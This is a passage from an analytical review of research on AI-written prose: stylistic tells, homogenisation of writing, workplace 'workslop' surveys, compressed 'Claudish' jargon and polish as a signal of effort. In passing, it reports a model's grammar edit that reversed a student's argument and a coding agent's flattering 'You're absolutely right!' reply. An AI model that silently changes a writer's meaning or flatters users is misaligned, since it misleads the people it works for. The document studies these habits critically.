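| Chat replies | Opus 5: 15.2 per 1,000 words | Opus 5.5: 0.8 per 1,000 words |
| Answers to 900 questions | Fable 5.1: 6.4 per answer | Fable 5.2: about one in every 20 answers |

Opus 5 used five times as many dashes in chat as in articles, so people who read only its chat replies would have noticed an overuse that people who read only its articles would not. The chat figure also has no obvious human baseline, because people rarely write 450-word replies to strangers' questions.

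The Fable 5.2 figures compare the model with its predecessor, not with human writers. Its answers were 43% shorter, which alone would reduce the number of dashes in each answer, but the drop in dashes is still about 98.6% after allowing for length. However, its estimated win rate against its predecessor on natural expression was only 25%. Its answers also became more direct, and their information density fell from the 100th percentile to the 55th.

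Well-known tells have become less common, but others have proved harder to remove. Across the model families, the average strength of 11 well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", fell by 21% to 50% between versions, and Astra now uses such tells 29% less often than people do. Yet Astra has slightly more tells in total than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The two models share only 45% of the tells in their combined list. If Sol has about 3,600, then about 2,300 of them remain in Astra, which adds about 1,400 of its own. Sol's articles use "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra's, while Astra's use "need not" 17 times as often as Sol's.

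Claude changed in the same way. Opus 5.5 uses "is genuinely" 1/26 as often as Opus 5 did, but "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. The total fell by just 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548.

Graphite also compared overall word frequencies, using a score that would be 0 if a model used every word exactly as often as people do. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, down from 0.064 for Opus 5, while Astra scored 0.109, up from 0.101 for Sol. Claude's score improved by 19% even though its tells hardly declined, because common words like "the" and "that" dominate the overall score, whereas the count of tells gives "dependable" as much weight as any other item. A model can therefore use common words about as often as people do and still overuse a couple of thousand others.

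### Each model's own habits

The linguist Karolina Rudnicka told The Economist that AI writing has no single style, just as human writing has none. Druck's data support this, with 65% of the tells of AI writing belonging to only one model family. Astra tends to correct and qualify, using "not necessarily" 17 times as often as Opus 5.5. Claude tends to use superlatives, and Opus 5.5 uses "the most powerful" 24 times as often as Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro often uses formal transitions such as "furthermore".

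The 65% figure probably somewhat overstates how much the models differ, because it depends on a cut-off. A phrase that Claude uses at three times the human rate and GPT at 1.9 times counts as Claude's alone, even though both overuse it. Reinhart and colleagues used a method that needs no cut-off. They trained a program to guess from the 66 grammatical features which of seven sources, a person or one of the six models, had written a passage. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. It mistook only 4.2% of machine texts for human ones.

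So the models' grammar also tended to differ by family. GPT-4o avoided joining clauses with "and", for example, while every Llama model joined them that way more often than people do. The program was less reliable on kinds of text it had not learned from. When Reinhart and colleagues tested versions of it on scientific abstracts by the older GPT-3.5, accuracy dropped sharply, and the versions trained on Llama base models did no better than chance.

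Models also differ in how they use dashes. Keleher, in *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, found that Claude Sonnet puts spaces around its em dashes far more often than not. Claude Opus seems to use one style throughout each reply, chosen at random, and Grok mixes several kinds of dash. This was one developer's small count, and it may not hold for later versions.

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, scored leading models on 144 personality traits and found that all of them came across as systematic, methodical and analytical, whichever company had made them. The models could still have separate idiolects, just as two equally methodical consultants can favour different phrases, such as "furthermore" and "not necessarily". The shared traits might explain why many readers feel that they recognise a single AI voice even though the phrases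 vary so much.

### Whether an overused phrase is a bad one

Critics often treat a list of tells as a list of mistakes. The counts can't support that, and Druck told Franzen that the study doesn't really pass judgement on quality. A program that counts participial clauses would give these two sentences the same score:

- The committee rejected the proposal, citing its cost.
- The committee rejected the proposal, underscoring its commitment to careful governance.

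The clause in the first sentence gives the reason for the decision in three words, while the clause in the second would fit almost any committee decision. "Rather than" can be just as useful. "The committee rejected the proposal rather than postponing it" rules out a reading that some people might otherwise have had. By contrast, "the vote was less like a verdict and more like a conversation" leaves the reader unsure how the vote went.

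Distance from the human rate also doesn't measure quality. Astra uses fewer em dashes than people do, and its rate is much further from the human rate than Opus 5's, but nobody complains that a text has too few.

The results also depend on which human texts are used for comparison. Graphite used articles from the web, where plenty of human writing is padded and formulaic, so a model could match it and still be tiresome to read. The Economist used its own prose, which has a strong house style, so it also checked the machine texts against three American news organisations and excerpts from hit novels. The fiction in Reinhart and colleagues' own collection is out of copyright, so much of it is about a century old or more. A model's prose may differ from that fiction because a machine wrote it or just because it is in modern English. The second collection helps separate these explanations, because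 programs trained on one collection could still pick out machine text in the other, typically with 93% to 98% accuracy.

The human language that models are compared with is also changing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an abrupt rise in "delve", "meticulous" and similar words in about 740,000 hours of podcasts after ChatGPT came out. Researchers can avoid this influence by comparing model output with older articles, but they may then mistake an ordinary change in the language for a machine habit. If they use new articles instead, a model may have helped write some of the human text.

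Where the phrases appear is better evidence of poor choice. Reinhart and colleagues point out that "tapestry" and "palpable" might suit an ornate novel, but the words GPT-4o overuses turned up in many kinds of writing, including some where readers would hardly expect them. If a model describes the palpable camaraderie of a wrestling team, a cathedral choir and a tax office, the subject probably had little influence on the wording, and the phrase doesn't help readers tell the three apart, though it may be true of them all.

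Even this evidence is indirect, because some phrases are useful in writing on almost any subject. "For example" is one of them. "This matters" also fits any subject, but if the next sentence explains that the rejected proposal would have paid for the town's only ambulance, an editor could delete "this matters" without losing anything. If no explanation follows, the reader has to trust the writer's claim that it matters.

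## Whether machine writing makes texts more alike

Counts of overused phrases compare the average machine text with the average human one, so they are of little use for judging how much the texts in each group differ from one another. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 604 of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The metaphor is a good one for someone who asks once, but a teacher who sets the exercise for thirty pupils, all of whom use a chatbot, might have to read it about two dozen times.

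Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of wording or style across many texts or writers. Nobody can detect it in a single text, and any harm falls mainly on people who read many texts of the same kind, such as teachers, editors and recruiters. Uniformity helps in some collections, such as weather forecasts, where standard wording lets regular readers skip straight to the numbers.

### Three ways to measure variety

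Ecologists need to summarise how varied the species in a forest or pond are, and linguists have borrowed two of their indices. If *p* is the share of each species, or here of each wording, then:

Shannon index = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Simpson index = 1 − Σ *p*²

The Shannon index is the average surprisal of a wording drawn at random from the collection, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base-2 logarithms. The Simpson index is the chance that two random draws give different wordings. Rare wordings affect it less than they affect the Shannon index. Raising *e* to the power of the Shannon index gives an effective number, which is the number of equally common wordings that would have the same Shannon index.

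Suppose two collections each contain 100 reports of a committee rejecting a proposal:

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| "rejected" | 25 | 85 |
| "turned down" | 25 | 5 |
| "voted against" | 25 | 5 |
| "threw out" | 25 | 5 |
| Shannon index | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Effective number | 4 | 1.8 |
| Simpson index | 0.75 | 0.27 |

Both collections contain the same four wordings, and any report in B could be as good as any in A. But B is less varied than a collection split evenly between two wordings.

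Another method compares meanings. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The method detects paraphrases that a word count would miss, but a shared topic or style also raises the score.

Researchers can also score each text for complexity and calculate the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Four essays that score 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and a variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. If they scored 4, 4, 6 and 6, the variance would be 1. This measures how much writers differ in how elaborately they write, but not whether they use the same phrases, because two texts with equal scores may have none in common.

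### News paragraphs from two generations of models

*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) compares New York Times articles with versions that six base models continued from each article's headline and first three words. The researchers used a hand-built computer grammar of English to label every construction and the grammatical type of every word. These types are much narrower than "noun" or "verb", and one might cover only verbs that need two complements, one of them a noun.

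The journalists used more varied constructions than the models but less varied word types. Human writers also differed more from one another than from any model, so the models' writing resembled an average of the humans' writing.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, repeated the comparison with articles from 2025 and six newer, instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The newspaper's variety had hardly changed. The newer models used less varied constructions than the older ones, and their variety of word types fell even more. Sentence length shows the change most plainly:

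| | New York Times, 2025 | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in tokens | 22.2 | 18.2–19.4 | 25.6–29.9 |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 32% | 35–39% | 1–4% |
| Sentence fragments | 12% | 10–13% | 2% |

A third of the newspaper's sentences are short, but the newer models wrote almost no short ones. These models also used fewer names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. Gude and colleagues suspect that training against false statements taught the models to avoid specifics. If so, readers of these paragraphs lose information as well as variety.

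The two generations had different prompts, however. The older models continued the text, while the newer ones had to write a single paragraph and got "two-three" as an example of how many sentences to use. Fitting a news story into two or three sentences requires long sentences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the prompt. The result does agree with Padmakumar and He, who reported in 2024 that writing with an instruction-tuned model made people's texts less varied in content.

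None of this evidence shows that uniform text is harder to read. For sentences of 31 to 35 tokens, the grammar program took 13 seconds per newspaper sentence and 8 seconds per GPT-4o sentence. These times are a poor measure of reading difficulty, though, because the program, unlike a reader, searches through every possible analysis of a sentence.

### Similar answers from different models

Different models may give much the same answer to a request, so a reader who tires of one may gain little by switching to another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real chats, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

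Some answers shared exact phrases. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", although that is less surprising because the same company made both models.

It is hard to judge whether a score of 0.8 is high. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. The difference matters because, as Schaeffer and colleagues explain, two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a language, a length and a tone, so they will look similar even if their ideas have nothing in common.

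Schaeffer and colleagues drew a stricter comparison from the original answers, using pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study. So answers repeat ideas more than the request alone would explain, but the effect is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

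The time metaphors are the best-known example from the original study. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. Their own 15 models had an effective number of 6.2 metaphors, but 132 of those answers listed several metaphors. Among the answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9.

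Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Neither team knows how often people today would make that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the paid participants' answers.

Newer models still repeat themselves across answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' pool of models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity of 0.8.

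### What polishing does to human writing

Many people write their own text and ask a model only to polish it. If the model pushes every draft towards the same style, these people's writing will become more alike too. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, using three studies that covered seven datasets and over 880,000 texts. The work has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

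Each text's complexity score was the average of five features. Four measured vocabulary, including the proportion of different words and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth was average dependency length.

The first study began with public writing from 2018 onwards, namely stories on Reddit, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The variance of the scores declined in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but each trend is open to other explanations:

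- The abstracts were already becoming more alike before ChatGPT. Over a third of their later monthly decline just continues the old trend.
- The variance for local news dropped abruptly at the launch, sooner than many reporters could have adopted the tool. The estimated share of machine-written articles did not predict the variance.
- For the Reddit stories, that share did predict later variance. But the test had to estimate 41 coefficients from about 62 months of data, so it is fragile.

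An experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives firmer evidence. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. They gave the models neutral instructions, such as "Rephrase the following text", and report that rewriting reduced the variance by 21% to 50%.

Variance fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons (two main instructions, three models and two kinds of text), and ten of those falls were significant. In the twelfth, where Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of abstracts, variance rose by 23%. Because variance uses squared distances, it makes the change look larger than it is. A fall of 21% to 50% means that a text's typical distance from the average shrank by 11% to 29%, so most of the differences between writers remained.

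The rewrites also kept the core content. The similarity between an original and its rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Four of the researchers also compared 20 stories with their rewrites and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3 for similarity of meaning. Rewrites can pass these checks and still read very differently. In one story, a prisoner is strapped to a chair. The plain-language rewrite has "I could still turn my body side to side", while the academic one has "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained".

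The other two studies examined what a text reveals about its author. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict traits such as age, personality and politics from people's writing, then applied the programs to rewritten versions. Accuracy fell for every trait. For age group, it dropped from 0.35 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would score 0.24. However, the programs were trained only on original texts, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar style, and programs trained on rewrites might find other clues.

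Individual clues gave mixed results. In the original texts, women used more negative emotion words than men, and rewriting removed most of the difference. Sourati and colleagues also count the link between extraversion and pronouns as weakened, but the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. It was already tiny, and the small drop took it below the usual threshold for significance.

### When an edit changes the argument

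Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reached a less comforting conclusion about meaning. They had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of those 55 used it little or not at all, and the rest had it generate much of their text.

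The heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than those of people without a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' would be. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

The researchers decided at random who could use the model, but the participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays without it. The trial therefore can't show how much of the increase the model caused.

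Abdulhai and colleagues studied editing separately, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that were collected from students in 2021. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay alone. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

The models changed the essays more than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' small changes took their essays in different directions. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added 57% to 90% more adjectives. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

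Some edits changed the writer's argument even when the request was to fix only the grammar. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America might not be ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the argument no longer made sense.

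The models received the expert's comments even when asked for grammar edits, so some changes of content may have been attempts to follow that advice. That can't fully explain the changes, because the shifts in emotional language were larger when the models received no comments.

Similar changes could affect decisions at work. Abdulhai and colleagues examined 18,000 peer reviews from a large AI conference, choosing papers that had one review by a person and one that a detector classed as machine-written. The human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, and the machine reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility, so an editor who relied on the machine reviews would get a different impression of the same papers.

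### How both findings about meaning can hold

Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting kept the core content, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that it changed the meaning. The two studies measured different things. A similarity score reflects the whole text, so it can stay very high even when swapping a few words, such as "benefits" and "drawbacks", reverses an essay's conclusion.

The kind of text matters too. The researchers checked meaning by hand only for stories, and a story about a prisoner strapped to a chair has no thesis to reverse. The student essays were arguments, so changing one sentence could reverse the writer's position.

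The two teams also worked on different scales. Abdulhai and colleagues mapped the essays, with an arrow from each first draft to its revision. All 86 essays are about self-driving cars, so the maps magnify fairly small differences. An arrow can look long even if its two drafts would count as nearly identical in a collection that also contained recipes and love letters.

Small changes can add up when they all go the same way. If a model makes each of 86 students' essays slightly more favourable to self-driving cars, most of the students might accept the edit as faithful, but someone who reads the whole set will see more agreement than the class really had.

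### One novelist's books

Most of this research compares large groups. In *From action to static descriptions*, Rettberg (2026) instead studies one author, the Norwegian crime novelist Jørn Lier Horst, and argues that writing with AI moved his style away from action and toward static description.

Gram (2026), in *Krimkongen skyter seg selv i foten*, recounts that the newspaper Aftenposten ran several of Horst's books through an AI detector, which flagged some of them to varying degrees. Horst replied that he uses AI to research subjects such as landscape, climate and police work, and to revise his language, much as he would use an editor.

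Rettberg found that the recent novels contain more nouns for body parts, as does *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that became notorious over AI use. Rettberg also points to descriptions whose two halves cancel each other out, such as when a character seems to have a good quality but secretly has another that negates it.

Comparing an author's books with his own earlier ones controls for differences between writers. But novelists' writing also changes for reasons other than AI, such as a new editor or a new kind of plot. In *the [noun] [verb]s the [other noun]*, Raven admits to describing characters through contradictions too, without ever using AI. Raven finds it plausible that language models also have this habit, and supposes that they picked it up from human writing.

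A change in Horst's style counts as homogenisation only if it brings his books closer to other people's. The body-part nouns his books share with *Shy Girl* are some evidence of this, but two authors are too few to show it. Comparing chapters saved before and after the AI revision would give better evidence, because it would separate the model's changes from Horst's own.

### Whether weaker writers simply improved

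A fall in variance doesn't prove that anything valuable has been lost, because weaker writers may have improved while strong writers stayed the same. The invented scores below show two ways four writers could become more alike.

| | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Low scorers catch up | 4, 6, 6, 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Everyone moves towards the middle | 3, 5, 5, 7 | 5 | 2 |

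The variance falls by 60% either way, but the mean rises only if the low scorers catch up. In Sourati and colleagues' monthly data, average complexity rose and the variance fell after ChatGPT's release, as expected if the objection is right.

More complex writing isn't necessarily better, though. A text scores higher if it repeats fewer words and puts related words further apart, and a skilled writer may choose to do neither. When a model raises such a writer's score, it may be making good plain prose more elaborate. The group of people posting stories in 2024 also differed from the group in 2018, so the average may have risen without any individual's writing changing.

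The essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' study provide some evidence against the objection. If the models had helped weak students catch up with strong ones, the edited essays should have been among the best human essays. On the maps, they were in an area that no human essay occupied, not even those that students had revised with an expert's advice. A flat map leaves out much detail, and 86 students on one topic is a small sample, but this looks more like a move to a separate style than catching up.

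A better test would use pairs of originals and rewrites, such as the 2,000 texts in Sourati and colleagues' experiment. Readers who didn't know which version was which would rate both for quality and answer questions about the content. If the objection is right, the weakest originals should improve the most and the best should get no worse. If the models instead make all texts more average, the best originals should get worse.

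## What readers report: workplace surveys and complaints

People who receive machine-written prose at work can report problems that comparing texts would not reveal, such as spending an hour working out what a colleague's memo meant. They are less reliable about the cause, because a memo can waste a reader's time through bad wording, wrong facts or a lack of substance.

### The workslop survey

Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) introduced the word "workslop" in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, an article for Harvard Business Review. They use it for AI-generated work that passes for good work but lacks the substance to advance a task. The team comes from BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In August and September 2025 they surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees online:

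- 40% said they had received workslop in the past month.
- Employees who had encountered it estimated that 15.4% of the content they received at work qualified.
- They spent an average of 1 hour 56 minutes dealing with each case.
- From these estimates and the employees' salaries, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month per affected person, or over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000.

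The figures are hard to reconcile. If someone received ten messages and documents a day, or about 200 a month, and 15.4% were workslop that took 1 hour 56 minutes each, they would spend about 60 hours a month dealing with it. A monthly cost of $186 would value that time at roughly $3 an hour. People probably estimated the time for a case that stuck in their memory. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 41% of participants could recall a specific instance that had affected their work.

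The survey also had no control group of people who received the same kind of work from colleagues who didn't use AI. The closest thing to a baseline comes from Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, who said in AB magazine that the nearly two hours is about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. On that estimate, AI accounts for about a sixth of the time, and about $1.6 million of the $9 million.

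Only some of the accounts describe trouble with understanding. A manager at a technology company couldn't tell what the sender of an email meant, and spent an hour or two gathering everyone to restate the information clearly. A retail director checked the information independently, held meetings about it and then redid the work, but a readable report with factual errors could lead to the same extra work. When the researchers asked how receiving workslop felt, 53% said annoyed, 22% said offended and 38% said confused, which is the closest of the three to difficulty in reading.

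BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* calls the $9 million "a floor, not a ceiling" and ends by advertising the company's coaching platform. Its chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, co-wrote the 2026 article, which blames workslop on management, and the company sells training for managers and their teams. But 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality, which is harder to attribute to salesmanship or a dislike of AI.

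### Surveys from 2026

A survey at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, supports the claim that the problem is common. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, report that 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated. Handling it took them a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads were more likely than other staff to have handled such material (73% against 50%).

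That comes to about 7 hours a month, twice the 3.4 hours that *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites from a survey of US desk workers who had received workslop. The JetBrains question covered anything respondents suspected was machine-made, good or bad, and some suspicions must have been wrong. JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so its commercial interest is the opposite of BetterUp's, but the invitation specifically asked AI sceptics to take part.

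Technical employees among the same staff said in 91% of their evaluations of coding agents (programs that write and edit software on instruction) that the agent had saved them time that week, by a median of 10 hours. If both numbers are right, senders gain far more time than readers lose, though they may not be the same people. But both are guesses, and people are bad at judging how long their work takes. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster.

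Larger surveys show similarly mixed results, but they don't measure the burden of reading separately. Researchers at the University of Melbourne surveyed 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Many reported gains in efficiency or innovation, while more than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks. The software company Workday surveyed 3,200 employees and estimated that correcting and rewriting poor AI output takes up about 37% of the time AI saves, according to Quartz. That total can include time people spend fixing drafts they generated themselves, which is different from reading someone else's draft because they already know what they meant.

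General opinions of AI content are even weaker evidence of reading difficulty. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 49% of US consumers said generative AI had made content quality worse, but the study itself links AI writing to greater engagement. People may dislike AI content in general and still respond to individual posts, especially if they don't know the author used AI.

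### From padding to compression

The older complaint is about length. *Generating words?*, a blog post on brandur.org, criticizes prose that takes 30 seconds to request and 10 minutes to read, and recommends that people who generate text keep it to three to five paragraphs.

*Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) traces the fame of "You're absolutely right!", the best-known verbal habit of 2025, to a bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked whether it should delete a piece of code, the user typed "Yes please", and the agent replied with the phrase, although the user hadn't claimed anything.

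In 2026, people who worked with coding agents increasingly complained that the prose was too compressed. Readers can find the same text both too compressed and meandering. In *I don’t want to read LLM output*, a contributor to a programming forum calls AI prose "incredibly dense and meandering" and adds that a post's word count no longer shows how much information it contains.

The compressed style soon got a nickname, Claudish, after Anthropic's Claude, though other coding agents use it as well. It takes terms from technical fields and applies them to almost anything:

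| Term | Original sense | Claudish sense |
|---|---|---|
| load-bearing | Of a wall, holding up what is above it | Something the rest depends on |
| gated on | Of a signal or process, held back until a condition is met | Unable to go ahead until something else happens |
| byte-identical | Of two files, the same in every byte | Exactly the same |

An agent writing in this style might report that "approval is gated on the load-bearing cost assumption". A plainer version is "The committee won't approve the proposal until someone confirms the cost estimate that the rest of it depends on." The first version is less than half as long, but it leaves out who has to approve and whether the assumption needs confirming or changing.

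Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, explains the difficulty in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*. Most of the terms already existed in separate fields, he says, but Claude draws on more of these fields than any one person is likely to know. Deng built a translator between English and Claudish that has had over a million views on X. The views show curiosity about the style but are weak evidence of how many people struggle with it. The translator is also partly a joke, since its host page, ProgramAsWeights' *English ↔ Claudish*, describes its Claudish as "deliberately over-engineered".

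Deng also says that people who get used to the style can understand it immediately, and admits to having started calling things "byte-identical". If that is typical, heavy users of coding agents may stop noticing that the prose is hard to read and forward it to colleagues who don't know the vocabulary.

### Three levels of Claudish

The blogger behind slhck.info separates three kinds of Claudish, and they cost readers different things.

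Level 1 consists of stock phrases such as "Honest caveat" and "It's not X, it's Y". They are easy to understand, but the blogger wants nobody to publish them, because people who ask for human attention should show human effort. Johanna Larsson also objects to the missing effort rather than the wording.

Level 2 is compression, with half-sentences, technical jargon and nouns used as adjectives. The blogger's example begins "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". This probably means putting a limit on the code that manages a study, so that a frozen study can't block a link into the program. Even a programmer would have to guess whether "cap" means a limit on time or on number.

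Level 3 affects whole documents. When someone reviews a report and asks Claude for a corrected version, Claude writes it for a reader who remembers the old one. The blogger describes a heading that read "the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated", although a new reader had never seen either statement. Other findings had labels such as "Retracted", and one report opened with a table of what had changed in version 3. The better heading gave the finding and named the lever.

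Readers may know every word in "the cause was misstated" and still not understand it, even after rereading, because the missing information is in another file. Suppose a first draft says that a committee rejected a proposal for good, and a reviewer points out that the committee only postponed it. The reviewer will understand a second draft headed "The rejection was overstated," but readers who haven't seen the first draft need a heading like "The committee postponed the proposal until next year."

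Examples like these are better evidence than irritation, because anyone can check whether the sentence makes sense. But much of the testimony is irritation. The same blogger compares working with Claude to living with a partner you no longer love and whose way of speaking you can't stand. For people who understand "load-bearing" but are sick of it, *How to stop Claude from saying load-bearing* (joladev, 2026) offers a short joke script that replaces "load-bearing" with "cooked" and "seam" with "whatchamacallit" on the user's screen.

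All these writers chose to complain, and most of them work with software. People who find an agent's reports clear have little reason to post about it, so the complaints can't show how many readers have trouble. Clark and colleagues' finding that leading models overuse constructions known to be hard to read gives the complaints some independent support.

The complaints also go out of date quickly. Jadhav describes a cycle in which users notice a phrase, report it as a bug, print it on a mug, and then stop seeing it after the next release. Claude Fable 5.2 writes less densely, so some of the 2026 complaints already describe models that people are replacing.

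### Polish as a sign of effort

Readers have often used polished prose to decide what deserves attention, because polish used to take effort. Economists call this a costly signal, and it is informative as long as people with something worthwhile to offer are more willing or able to make the effort. Language models can produce polished prose with almost no effort from the writer, which makes it harder for readers to decide what deserves attention, even if every sentence is easy to read.

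Suppose a manager receives 100 reports, of which 20 are useful. When polishing a report takes effort, 80% of the useful reports are polished, and so are 20% of the useless ones. When polishing takes no effort, 80% of both kinds are polished.

| | Polished and useful | Polished and useless | Share of polished reports that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish takes effort | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Polish is free | 16 | 64 | 20% |

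A manager who reads only polished reports now has to open 80 instead of 32 to find the same 16 useful ones, which is no better than choosing at random.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review). They used a detector to identify abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and counted a paper as better if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024.

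More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of language model use, but a lower chance in papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same pattern. Researchers who adopted models also posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, so editors had more papers to sort through, and complex writing no longer helped them do it.

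The reversal doesn't show that a model's help made any paper worse. Researchers with weak results may rely on models more, and the detector probably misses papers whose authors edited the output heavily, so the flagged papers may come from less careful writers. Long words and sentences are also a crude measure of polish. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) concludes that the overall effect on research remains limited, but it examined vocabulary, topics and paper structure and didn't test whether good writing still indicates good work.

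Job applications provide a more direct test, because researchers can see how readers respond. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some members a tool that writes a cover letter for a job post with one click. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter's keywords matched the post and whether the employer replied fell by 52%.

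The decline also affected letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it. Some of those letters may have been written with other models, because GPT-4 had appeared a month earlier. But people who still wrote their own letters probably got less credit for the effort.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimated what the lost signal was worth on the same site. Before language models, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. In a simulated market where letters reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

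The simulation is an extreme case. In the actual market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, though their data end five months after the launch. But employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%. This helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

Kusumegi and colleagues expect journal editors to turn to authors' reputations and institutions in the same way. *Generating words?* describes its writer's similar habit with blog posts, which is to start skimming after two paragraphs unless the author is known not to use a model. This reader will therefore also skim posts that unfamiliar authors wrote without a model.

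## How often models use constructions that are hard to read

In October 2026, Clark and colleagues published a study of how often 14 language models used six constructions that earlier experiments had linked to harder reading. They compared the models' rates with those in human writing and in paraphrases of the models' own sentences.

### The six constructions

The examples below come from the models' replies, and the plainer versions are invented.

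| Construction | Example | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequence | "verified red" | checked that it failed |
| Long dependency | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | A cat is much calmer if it can always get up and away |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
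| Verb made from a noun | "calendar it" | put it on the calendar |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that usually needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | We keep coming back to the same point |

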